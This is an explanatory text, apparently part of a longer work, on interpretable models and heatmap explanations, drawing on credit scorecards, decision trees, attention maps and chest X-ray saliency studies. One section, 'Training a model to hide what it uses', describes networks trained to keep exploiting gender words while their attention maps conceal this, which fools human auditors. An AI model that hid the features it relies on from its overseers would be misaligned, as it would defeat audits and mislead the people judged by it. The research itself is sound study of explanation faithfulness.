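Scorecards like those behind many credit refusals, also called scoring systems, can give a risk instead of a yes or no. Rudin shows one with five items, which estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison or jail:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | 1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
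| Aged 18 to 24 on release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores two points and has an estimated risk of 73.1%. The card shows which facts affected the score and what the estimated risk would have been without them. At 25, the same person would have scored one point and had an estimated risk of 50%. The amount of risk a point adds depends on the starting score. Going from zero to one adds 23 percentage points, while going from three to four adds only seven.

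An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the card's items and points, though the card looks like something a probation officer might have drawn up. RiskSLIM gives each candidate feature a whole number of points from −10 to 10, and searches for the combination that minimises a penalty for bad risk estimates plus λ for each feature with nonzero points. With 20 candidate features there are 21²⁰ possible cards, or about 3 followed by 26 zeros. A statistician could instead round the weights of an ordinary regression model, but Rudin says this tends to produce inaccurate cards. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a card by hand, adding and removing items, before RiskSLIM helped.

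People have used hand-made scorecards for much longer. In a 1928 model for predicting parole violations, men received points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Listing the points makes these prejudices easy to find, but they still affect the predictions.

Additive models replace the points with a curve for each feature. To score a person, the model adds up the heights of the curves at that person's values. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support*, Zapata Gonzalez (2026) writes this as a sum of functions, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) and so on, each of which a reader can inspect as a graph. A plain linear model uses only straight lines, so each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin objects that this is wrong for rearrest, where the risk should fall with age and then level off. An additive model can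 fit that curve. RiskSLIM's two age items approximate it crudely, with one step down at 25 and another at 40.

The curves get harder to interpret when features interact. If a lender cared about debt only when an applicant had no steady income, a single debt curve couldn't show this, because the same curve applies to everyone. Some additive models include terms for pairs of features, but then the reader has to interpret a surface instead of a curve.

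### Reasons that made no difference

Suppose another tree for the loan data tests income first, then late payments, and tests debt only when the first two tests don't settle the decision. It also gets all eight cases right. This tree refuses everyone with late payments, whatever their income. But the refused applicant's path is "steady income, late payments, refuse", which, read as an explanation, wrongly makes her steady income one of the reasons for refusing her.

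Logicians can describe this error precisely. Under the definition in *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a set of features is sufficient if everyone who shares those features with the applicant gets the same decision, whatever else is in their file. The set is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. The applicant's only minimal sufficient reason is late payments. "Steady income and late payments" is sufficient but not minimal, because late payments alone are sufficient.

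Some decisions have several minimal sufficient reasons, which can differ in size. The applicant in the last row of the table has no steady income, high debt and late payments. Her late payments alone are enough for a refusal, and so are her unsteady income and high debt together. A letter that cited only the late payments would be correct, but she would still be refused after clearing them. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) gives an example in which a tree's decision about a woman called Susan follows from her age and blood type, and also from her age and weight, and the logic doesn't determine which of these reasons she should be given.

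A path can contain unnecessary conditions because it records only the answers along one route. *ReasonX* (2026) notes that it ignores other routes through the tree that end in the same prediction. To see that income was irrelevant to the refusal, a reader has to check the branch for people without a steady income, where late payers are also refused.

#### Can a better tree avoid the problem?

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that choosing a smaller tree does not generally eliminate redundant conditions. Even the four-leaf loan tree has a redundant condition in two of its paths. One path approves applicants with a clean record, no steady income and low debt, so the lack of a steady income appears among the reasons for approval. The other refuses applicants with a clean record, no steady income and high debt, so the clean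 record appears among the reasons for refusal.

For some rules, any decision tree will have at least one path that includes unnecessary answers. Izza and colleagues prove this with a model that returns yes for anyone who has at least one of m features. A tree has to test the features in some order, so a person whose only feature is tested last gets a path of m answers, even though the last answer alone is enough for a yes.

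Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues found redundant conditions in most of the trees they examined, which came from textbooks, surveys and several learning programs. In published trees from algorithms designed to find optimal small trees, between 55% and 75% of paths contained redundant conditions. One path had five conditions, of which two were enough.

To remove unnecessary conditions from a path, an algorithm drops each condition in turn and checks whether the rest still rule out every other outcome. For the refused applicant, it first drops "steady income". Every path for late payers still ends in refusal, so that condition stays out. It then drops "late payments", which makes approval possible, so that condition goes back in and becomes her explanation. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of features. *Formally Explaining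 Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a related method, which looks for as many facts as possible that could change without affecting the output and keeps the others as the explanation.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable, if interpretable means that their explanations are short. That seems too strong for small trees. A path with redundant conditions still faithfully records the tests the tree applied, and a person who can see all four leaves can work out which answers mattered. The argument is stronger when a lender sends each applicant only her own path through a large tree. She can't check the other branches, and would naturally assume that every condition in the letter counted against her.

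#### Different trees for the same decisions

The two loan trees make identical decisions but put the questions in a different order. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, found that this is common. On the COMPAS data, they collected every small tree whose objective value was close to the best. This gave 12,785 trees on average, but only 2,135 different ways of deciding. The rest were duplicates with the questions rearranged or with pointless questions added.

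The order also affects a popular measure of how important each feature is, which adds up the reduction in Gini impurity wherever a tree uses the feature. Income and debt play exactly the same part in the loan rule, but in the four-leaf tree, which tests income before debt, income scores 0.063 and debt scores 0.125. If the algorithm had broken the tie the other way, the scores would be reversed. An applicant who read that debt matters twice as much as income would be misled by an arbitrary choice the algorithm made when building the tree.

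McTavish and colleagues solve both problems by rewriting the tree as a set of alternatives with no order. The loan model becomes:

- **Approve** if there are no late payments and the income is steady, or if there are no late payments and the debt is low.
- **Refuse** if there are late payments, or if the income is not steady and the debt is high.

All trees that make the same decisions have the same rewritten form, which has no redundant conditions. The rewritten form can also give a decision when some information is missing. If the lender knows about the late payments but not the income, it can't get past the first question in the income-first tree, but it can already refuse the loan under the rewritten rule.

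### How large can a readable model be?

There is no agreed limit on how large a model can be and still be understood. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Her 2025 standard is a model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. Both are rules of thumb, and a particular reader may still not understand a model that meets either one.

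A decision tree can explain a single decision (a local explanation) more easily than it can explain how all decisions are made (a global explanation). A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches any decision in ten questions, so each loan applicant could follow her own path. But a regulator who wanted to know how the lender treats everyone would have to read all 1,024 paths. Removing redundant conditions shortens the individual explanations but does little to make the whole tree easier to understand.

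Random forests go well beyond this limit. A forest combines the predictions of many trees, often hundreds, by voting or averaging. Each tree may be readable, but no single path is the reason for the result. Minimal sufficient reasons also become much harder to find. To show that a set of facts does not settle the decision, someone has to find a path to the opposite result in each of at least half the trees, and no two of these paths may contradict each other. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) translates this check into the clique problem, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to each other. Computer scientists know of no fast way to solve it in general.

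People who use forests usually settle for a ranking of features. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a forest to predict heart disease and added up the impurity reductions for each feature across all the trees. The type of chest pain ranked near the top. They point out that such a ranking does not show whether a high value raises or lowers the risk, at what value the feature starts to matter, or how it combines with others. A patient would learn that the model relies heavily on the type of chest pain, but not whether hers raised or lowered her predicted risk.

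Even a small model can be hard to understand, because some data have no features that mean anything to a reader. Rudin accepts that a model using only a few pixels of a photograph would make no sense, so she wants other kinds of interpretable model for images. Words can also be a problem, and a defendant reading the five-item card may need someone to explain what an arrest under a local ordinance is.

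### Shortening a model into readable rules

Researchers have also tried to shorten models that are open but too long to read. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started with an equation that predicts loan defaults by multiplying 42 features together, each raised to its own power. They shortened it in several ways and measured what each version lost. In the table below, predictive performance has a maximum of 1, and random guessing would score about 0.10. Agreement is 1 if the short version ranks borrowers in the same order as the full equation.

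| Version | What it keeps | Performance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | All 42 features | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Pruned equation | About seven features, with their exact powers | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| Directional rule | The same features, but only whether each raises or lowers the risk | 0.642 | 0.568 |
| Scorecard | Points for being on the risky side of a cut-off | 0.329 | 0.206 |
| Tally | A count of how many cut-offs the borrower fails | 0.300 | 0.196 |

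Dropping 35 features made the predictions only slightly worse, but replacing amounts of money with yes/no conditions made them much worse. This is partly because of how Lumadjeng and colleagues built the cards. They set each cut-off at the median value instead of searching for a good one, to isolate the effect of each simplification. An algorithm such as RiskSLIM, which optimises the points, might do considerably better. The results also varied between datasets. On one about credit card defaults, the directional rule predicted as well as the full equation.

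The agreement column matters for honesty because the pruned equation is a faithful explanation only if the lender uses it to decide. If the lender decides with all 42 features and shows customers the pruned version, it is giving them an approximation that ranks some borrowers differently.

The point scores did worst on a card fraud dataset, where performance fell from 0.675 for the pruned equation to 0.018 for the scorecard. To protect customers' privacy, the features in that dataset are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original ones. A scorecard based on them would predict badly, and a cardholder could not understand an item such as "component 14 is above the median".

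Lumadjeng and colleagues also asked 36 people, nearly all finance professionals or AI researchers, to compare the versions for two datasets. The participants found the three rule-like versions easier to understand than the pruned equation, but disagreed about which was best. Finance professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred the point-based versions in 72% of theirs. The participants were experts stating preferences, so their answers are weak evidence of what a loan applicant would find clear.

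Researchers also use large language models to write readable rules from the start. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a language model statistical summaries of patient data and suggested thresholds based on medical knowledge. The model drafts a short program of if-then rules or points, with conditions such as an age of at least 65 or a systolic blood pressure below 90, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. Xu and colleagues report that the resulting programs predict about as well as leading methods on several medical datasets. The finished program runs without the language model, so doctors can read and test every line used to make a decision. They can also look through earlier versions to see what changed. Unlike CORELS, this method doesn't prove that its rules are the best possible.

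### The model's reasons and causes in the world

In Lumadjeng and colleagues' seven-feature rule, a *high* income is one of the signs of default. This correctly describes the fitted equation, in which income counts only in combination with six other facts, such as how much the borrower has already repaid. It does not mean that a pay rise makes people default. A readable model shows the patterns that a learning algorithm found useful for prediction, and those patterns need not be causes.

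Mistaking a predictive pattern for a causal one can be dangerous. Padmanabhan and colleagues recall a medical model that had learned that patients with asthma run a lower risk of complications. Doctors treat these patients more aggressively, and the model did not account for that care. A hospital that relied on this pattern might send asthma patients home. If the model had been a rule list, any doctor could have noticed the odd rule, which is an advantage of readable models. But the doctor would need medical knowledge to see that it was wrong, since nothing in the list would distinguish it from the sensible rules. Angelino and colleagues say that the rule lists CORELS produces are not causal models and cannot be used for making policy.

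The same gap affects anyone who uses a readable model to plan ahead. An applicant with a copy of the lender's model could change one entry, such as her income, and see what the model would decide. Zapata Gonzalez explains that this can give a wrong answer about the real world because, if one feature influences another, changing the first while holding the second fixed describes a situation that may never arise. A better-paid job would probably also help the applicant pay off her debt and pay her bills on time. The model's decision would be for someone with the new income and the old debts, but after a year in the new job her debts may have changed too.

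## Do attention maps show why a model decided as it did?

Rule lists and point scores suit tabular data, but many systems process text or images. These systems are usually neural networks, and a common way to explain one is a heatmap, a copy of the text or image in which colour marks the parts that supposedly mattered most. For text, the colours often come from attention weights, which are numbers the network computes while producing its output. Attention weights are attractive as explanations because they don't depend on a post-hoc method, but they can be a poor summary of the network's calculation even though they are part of it.

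### How attention works

A neural network turns each word of a text into a list of numbers. Attention is a way of mixing these lists into one, with some words contributing more than others. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out the steps for the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models:

1. The network gives each word a score. It derives a "key" from the word and compares it with a "query", a list of numbers for the position that needs the information. A better match gives a higher score.
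2. It turns the scores into shares with a function called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The shares are the attention weights. They are all positive and add up to 1.
3. It derives a "value" from each word, multiplies the value by the word's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the lender replaces its loan rule with a small network that reads a note about each applicant and refuses anyone whose total is below zero. Three words in the refused applicant's note affect the total: "late", "indebted" and "salaried". To keep the arithmetic simple, each word's value is a single number.

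| Word | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 1.95 | 7.0 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 |
| indebted | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| salaried | 0.69 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |

The total is −0.6, so the network refuses her. An attention map of the note would colour "late" much more strongly than the other words, and she would conclude that she should clear her late payments.

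If the weights were 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 instead, the total would still be −0.6, but the map would highlight "indebted" and she would conclude that she should pay off her debts. The same output can therefore come with two maps that suggest different remedies.

Attention maps also can't distinguish reasons for a refusal from reasons against it, because attention weights are never negative. In the example's original map, "salaried" is coloured twice as strongly as "indebted", although being salaried counted in her favour.

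### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights that explain a decision should rank the words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and that changing the weights should change the output. They tested this on networks that classified texts such as film reviews and hospital discharge summaries, answered questions, or predicted whether one sentence followed from another. Most were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information from each word to the next.

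They compared attention with the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's numbers, and with the change in the output when they deleted the word. They scored agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On film reviews, attention agreed with the gradient at 0.37 and with deletion at about 0.30. On messages about baseball and hockey, its agreement with the gradient averaged only about 0.1. The gradient and deletion generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so random noise is unlikely to fully explain the low agreement.

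When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately, agreement between attention and the gradient on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that the recurrent network causes much of the disagreement. It may mix information from "waste" into the numbers for "was", several words away, before attention is applied, and the map then colours "was".

To see whether different weights would change the output, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the real ones but moved the output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, shuffling barely changed the output, and the search found very different weights within that limit. In one negative film review, the real weights highlighted "waste", but substitute weights that highlighted "was" gave practically the same output. The main exception was a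 task in which a few telling words in a discharge summary showed that a patient had diabetes. Moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested networks that sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic. They left the words in place, set the largest attention weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they still added up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. For comparison, they also removed a random weight. In 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. When only one did, it was usually that of the largest weight, so attention did carry some information.

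Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention step, ranking the weights by gradient changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking them by attention did. Without that mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. They concluded that attention predicts importance only noisily.

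#### Do substitute weights prove anything?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the substitute weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else it does, whereas weights that an experimenter inserts by hand, separately for each text, don't come from any trained model. The average film review in the data also has 179 words and punctuation marks, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same total.

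The loan example supports this objection. If "late" is deleted under the original weights and the rest are rescaled, "indebted" gets a third of the attention and "salaried" gets two thirds, so the total becomes +0.33 and the network approves the loan. Under the swapped weights, the same deletion gives −0.56, and the network still refuses. The two sets of weights therefore give the same total for the full note but lead to different decisions when "late" is removed. If the lender's network really produces the original weights, "late" is a good explanation of its refusal, even though other weights could also have given −0.6.

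Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore proposed tests that use whole trained models. They first forced networks to give every word equal weight. On a task that sorted news articles by topic, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention weights can't explain much about a network that performs almost as well without them. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights mattered there.

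They also succeeded in training rival networks to imitate the original's predictions while using attention weights as different from the original's as possible. On film reviews, one rival with very different weights scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But the rivals' weights seemed to contain less information about the words. When a simple network that saw each word in isolation had to use the original's weights, it scored 0.905 on film reviews. With equal weights it scored 0.863, and with a rival's weights only 0.700. The rival's weights again did much worse than the original's on two of the other three datasets, but did just as well on the third.

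Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether "explanation" means a plausible account or a faithful one. They argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". That is reasonable, since even under the simple loan rule, one refusal can have several sufficient reasons. But a refused applicant needs a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments show only that the weights of some trained networks contain useful information about words, not that an ordinary attention map would give her a faithful explanation.

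Later reviews mostly found that the answer varies from case to case. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes a study in which attention agreed with other importance measures on tasks that compare two texts, but not on single-text tasks. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention often highlights much the same words that people pick out themselves, which is evidence of plausibility. It also reports that attention's value as an explanation depends on the dataset and the model.

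### Training a model to hide what it uses

These experiments assumed that nobody was trying to influence the map. A lender facing an audit might have a motive to do so. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed how easily it could. They chose a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr", and added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

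**penalty = −λ × log(1 − share of attention on forbidden words)**

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to making correct predictions. The formula allows the network to use the forbidden words, as long as it gives them little attention.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, in data arranged so that gender was a useful clue. The table shows the results for a recurrent network.

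| Version | Accuracy | Attention on gender words |
|---|---|---|
| No gender words in the text | 93.3% | none |
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | 50.3% |
| Training with the penalty | 96.4% | 0.08% |

The network trained with the penalty kept the whole advantage that gender words provide, but its map hardly highlighted them. The effect was starker when the network had to identify a person's gender, which the pronouns revealed. Accuracy stayed at 100% while attention on the pronouns fell to almost nothing, and removing the pronouns cut accuracy to 63.3%. The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer, but not always on smaller networks. On one film-review task, the recurrent network's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%.

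Pruthi and colleagues found that the networks got around the penalty in two ways. The recurrent network passed information from a pronoun to the words beside it before the attention step. Even when the researchers set all remaining attention on pronouns to zero, the network still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A network that couldn't pass information along instead increased the magnitude of the pronouns' values. In the loan example, "late" could have a weight of only 0.01 and still contribute −0.7 if its value were −70.

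Three graduate students who saw the ordinary maps thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated maps, they didn't suspect it in any prediction. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a model ignored gender just because its attention map barely highlights gender words. The researchers designed these networks to mislead, though, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps.

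### What happens after the weights

An attention weight is only one factor in a word's effect. For a transformer with a single layer of attention, Lopardo and colleagues derived an exact formula for the gradient and an approximate one for LIME, a post-hoc method that removes words at random and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. Both formulas multiply the attention weight by other quantities, including the word's value and the weights of the network's final layer. If the final layer cancels out a word's value, the main part of that word's effect disappears, however much attention the word received.

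The gradient also takes account of the fact that a change in a word can change how attention is shared out. Raising one word's score draws weight away from the others, so the output changes at a rate equal to that word's weight times the gap between its value and the current total. With the original weights in the loan example, these rates are:

- **late:** 0.7 × (−1 + 0.6) = −0.28
- **indebted:** 0.1 × (−1 + 0.6) = −0.04
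- **salaried:** 0.2 × (1 + 0.6) = +0.32

The output is most sensitive to the score of "salaried", even though "late" has more than three times as much attention. Neither ranking is wrong, because the weights show how the network mixed the words for this note, while the rates show how the total would change if the scores changed slightly.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful information than attention weights alone, though they accept that no method is entirely satisfactory. In their example of a review, attention gave the most weight to the word "popular", while all the other methods they compared gave a different result.

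*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) notes that attention sometimes settles on commas, full stops and the markers that separate pieces of text. It attributes this partly to "combinatorial shortcuts", in which later parts of the network use the pattern of attention weights as information. For instance, a network could attend to the comma whenever a review is negative and to the full stop whenever it is positive. The later layers could then use the choice of punctuation mark to identify the verdict. For a negative review, the attention map would highlight the comma, even though it had nothing to do with the reviewer's opinion.

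### Many layers and heads

Modern transformers apply attention many times. Each layer has several "heads" that compute separate sets of weights in parallel, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), LLaMA-3.2-3B, a fairly small language model, has 28 layers with 24 heads each. It therefore produces 672 sets of weights for a single text, and each set has weights for every position in the text. To show a lay person one map, someone has to choose a head or combine the weights from different heads.

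Lopardo and colleagues identify the average and the maximum as the two most common ways to combine the weights from different attention heads. The choice between them can reverse the result. Suppose one head gives three words weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. The averages are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so the middle word ranks highest. The maximums are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.55, so the middle word ranks lowest.

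Layers cause a different problem, because information moves between positions. A network might copy the meaning of "late" to a comma in one layer and then attend to the comma in the next. Attention rollout is meant to trace this movement by multiplying weights across layers. If the comma took 0.8 of its mixture from "late", and the final position took 0.9 of its mixture from the comma, this route gives "late" a share of 0.72. Attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the output. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) points out that rollout assumes the weights represent proportional mixing. A small share of the mixture can have a large effect, as the −70 in the earlier example shows.

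Most experiments in the 2019 dispute used small networks that classified texts, so their numbers may not apply to current language models. Newer studies of transformers give further reasons for caution. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers told a language model not to use a particular word, then compared the cases where it obeyed with those where it didn't. In the most difficult cases, where most failures happened, the average share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The share on the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both. Someone looking only at these averages couldn't tell whether the model was about to follow the instruction. However, averaging over many attention heads could have hidden a difference in a few of them.

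The same study calls attention a "routing" signal, meaning that it shows where information could travel but not whether the model used it. Researchers now tend to find out what an attention head does by switching it off or altering it and measuring the effect on the output, a change described in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Attention maps are still popular for debugging, according to *In Transformer We Trust?*. That use is easier to defend because an engineer can test a suspicious pattern before acting on it, while a refused applicant usually has only the map.

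### Heatmaps for images

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and treats them much like words, so it also produces attention maps. Many other image heatmaps, often called saliency maps, use gradients. The simplest show how strongly the score for a class, such as "pneumonia", would respond to a small change in each pixel. Grad-CAM, a popular variant, uses gradients to combine patterns detected inside the network into a coarse map for one class.

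These maps can look smoother and more detailed than the information behind them. One chest X-ray model tested in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used images 320 pixels wide, but its internal grid had only ten cells in each direction. Software enlarges the grid to fit the X-ray, so a soft-edged red patch over a lung may come from a few cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

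Rudin illustrates another weakness with a photograph of a Siberian husky. The heatmap for why the image might show a husky is almost the same as the one for why it might show a transverse flute, and both highlight the dog. A person who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, but it can't explain why the model chose "husky" over "flute", because it shows only where the model found information, not how the model used it.

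A plain attention map is necessarily the same whichever class someone wants explained, because the network computes only one set of weights for each image. The loan note has the same limitation, since the same map would accompany an argument for approval or for refusal.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heatmaps for a vision transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They hid patches of each scan, from most to least important according to the heatmap, and recorded the model's confidence as they went. If a heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so its average should be low. The average was 0.512 when patches were hidden at random, 0.413 with attention rollout, 0.407 with attention from the last layer and 0.336 with Grad-CAM maps for a specific class. When they removed the class information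 from Grad-CAM by averaging its maps over all classes, the figure rose to 0.475, worse than both attention methods. Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come largely from showing what matters for a particular class.

The attention maps clearly beat random order, so they did contain information about what the model used. But the margin depended on how the researchers hid the patches. When they painted patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and random order scored 0.355, probably because black squares look so unlike a real scan that they disrupt the model's predictions wherever they are. The differences were clear only when the researchers blocked the patches inside the network. A hospital could therefore get a favourable or unfavourable result for the same heatmap depending on which test it chose. The model was also right only 57% of the time, so the methods might rank differently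 on a more accurate model.

### Does the map depend on the model at all?

A heatmap can look sensible without reflecting anything the model learned. For example, an edge detector will outline the dog in any photograph of one, and a viewer might mistake the outline for the model's evidence. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones and produced the heatmap again. Since this erases what the network learned, a heatmap that hardly changes can't have been reflecting that learning.

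They illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient explanation is just the two weights, so changing the weights must change the explanation. For a deep network, they randomised the learned numbers all at once, layer by layer, and in one layer at a time with the rest left unchanged. Another test trains a network on data with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "bus". If a map depends on what the network learned about the labels, it should look different after this training.

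*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM among the popular methods that failed. Their maps were largely independent of the model and its training data, even though they did well on other measures. But a failure isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label.

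A map that passes this test can still distort how the model reached its decision. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the model learned, which is necessary for any good explanation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from a redesigned vision transformer changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model, so its maps were not just tracing edges in the image. Finding out whether a clinician could rely on a map requires a different kind of test.

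### Tests on medical images

One such test is whether the hottest point of a heatmap falls where radiologists see the disease. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on a convolutional network (an older design that builds up patterns from neighbouring pixels) and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from one US hospital. On X-rays from Stanford Hospital, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the outline drawn by radiologists for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

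The results varied widely by disease. With the convolutional network, the map found an enlarged heart, which is a large and easy target, 96.4% of the time at the training hospital. It found thickening of the lung lining only 5.3% of the time at two hospitals in Hanoi.

When a heatmap misses the diseased area, it may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model used something other than the disease. For example, if a model recognised a collapsed lung by the drainage tube used to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and fail the test. A map might also highlight the right area by accident. Tests of location therefore measure agreement with radiologists but can't establish whether a map is faithful to the model.

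Attention maps have done better than Grad-CAM in some medical work. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes a study of collapsed lungs in which attention maps from vision transformers marked the abnormal area more accurately, and physicians rated them more highly. This favours attention maps if a hospital wants to show radiologists where to look. The physicians' ratings, though, are evidence that the maps were plausible, not that they show why the model decided as it did.

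#### Can a heatmap reveal a mistake?

Hospitals often show heatmaps in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model has used the wrong part of an image. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps contain the information a doctor would need to do this. There were many mistakes to catch, since between 47% and 66% of the findings their models flagged were false alarms, depending on the model and hospital.

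Each heatmap's score was the share of its heat inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means the heat is spread evenly, and a higher score means it is concentrated on the chest. For the convolutional network, the typical score was about 1.6 for both correct flags and false alarms. The model's mistaken evidence for a disease was usually in the chest too, so the maps of false alarms looked as anatomically sensible as those of correct flags.

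The researchers then scored how well this measure separated correct flags from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the training hospital, the heatmap measure scored 0.484 for the convolutional network, while the model's confidence scored 0.646. Adding the heatmap measure to a warning system based on confidence never improved the score by more than 0.011 at any hospital, for either model.

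Using the heatmap could also make the warnings worse. At the training hospital, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany mistakes, once the researchers took confidence into account, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct flags. A warning system tuned at the training hospital therefore used the heatmap in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags in Hanoi cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps cut it only to 50.3%.

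Both models had passed the randomisation test, and the convolutional network's map is linked even more closely to the model. Before Grad-CAM discards the negative cells, the map's cells add up exactly to the score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore accurately shows where the network's final evidence was located. It still couldn't reveal mistakes, because strong evidence in a sensible place can be wrong.

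The study's measure can't show whether the heat is on the right part of the chest, and a radiologist might notice something it doesn't capture. The study also didn't test attention maps designed for transformers. But two other explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, were no better at identifying the transformer's mistakes, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to Grad-CAM.

### What a map can safely be said to show

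People who look at a heatmap tend to supply their own caption, such as "The model refused you because of this word" or "The model saw the tumour here". The evidence supports narrower ones:

| Map | A caption that would be true |
|---|---|
| Attention weights from one head | "At this step, the network took this share of its mixture from this position." |
| Attention rollout | "This word's share would be this large if every layer only mixed information in proportion to its weights." |
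| Gradient map | "A tiny change here would move the score for this class by this much." |
| Grad-CAM for the convolutional X-ray model | "The final layer's evidence in favour of this disease was located here." |

A developer who has hidden the highlighted areas and rerun the model can add to the caption how far the model's confidence fell, provided they also state how they hid the areas. A patient cannot learn from any of these captions whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its brightness or a tube lying across it, or whether the diagnosis is right.

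An accurate caption for the loan applicant's attention map would be that "late" received 70% of the attention in her note. She can't tell from this whether the word counted against her, or whether the network would have approved her without it. The lender can find out by deleting the word and running the network again. The total then rises from −0.6 to +0.33, which supports telling her that "late" made the difference. The word's colour on the map doesn't support that claim.

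## How do post-hoc explanations of a black box work?

Deleting one word from the loan note and running the network again is a simple post-hoc explanation. The main post-hoc methods extend this idea by altering the facts of a case, running the model on the altered version and recording the output. Most of these methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

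Suppose the lender uses its three yes/no features again but now decides with a neural network. The network makes the same decision as the loan rule in all eight rows of the table, but the staff can't tell this from the numbers inside it. They can only submit applications, real or invented, and get back 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. The network returned 0 for the applicant with a steady income, high debt and late payments, and the staff must explain the refusal to her.

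### Surrogate trees

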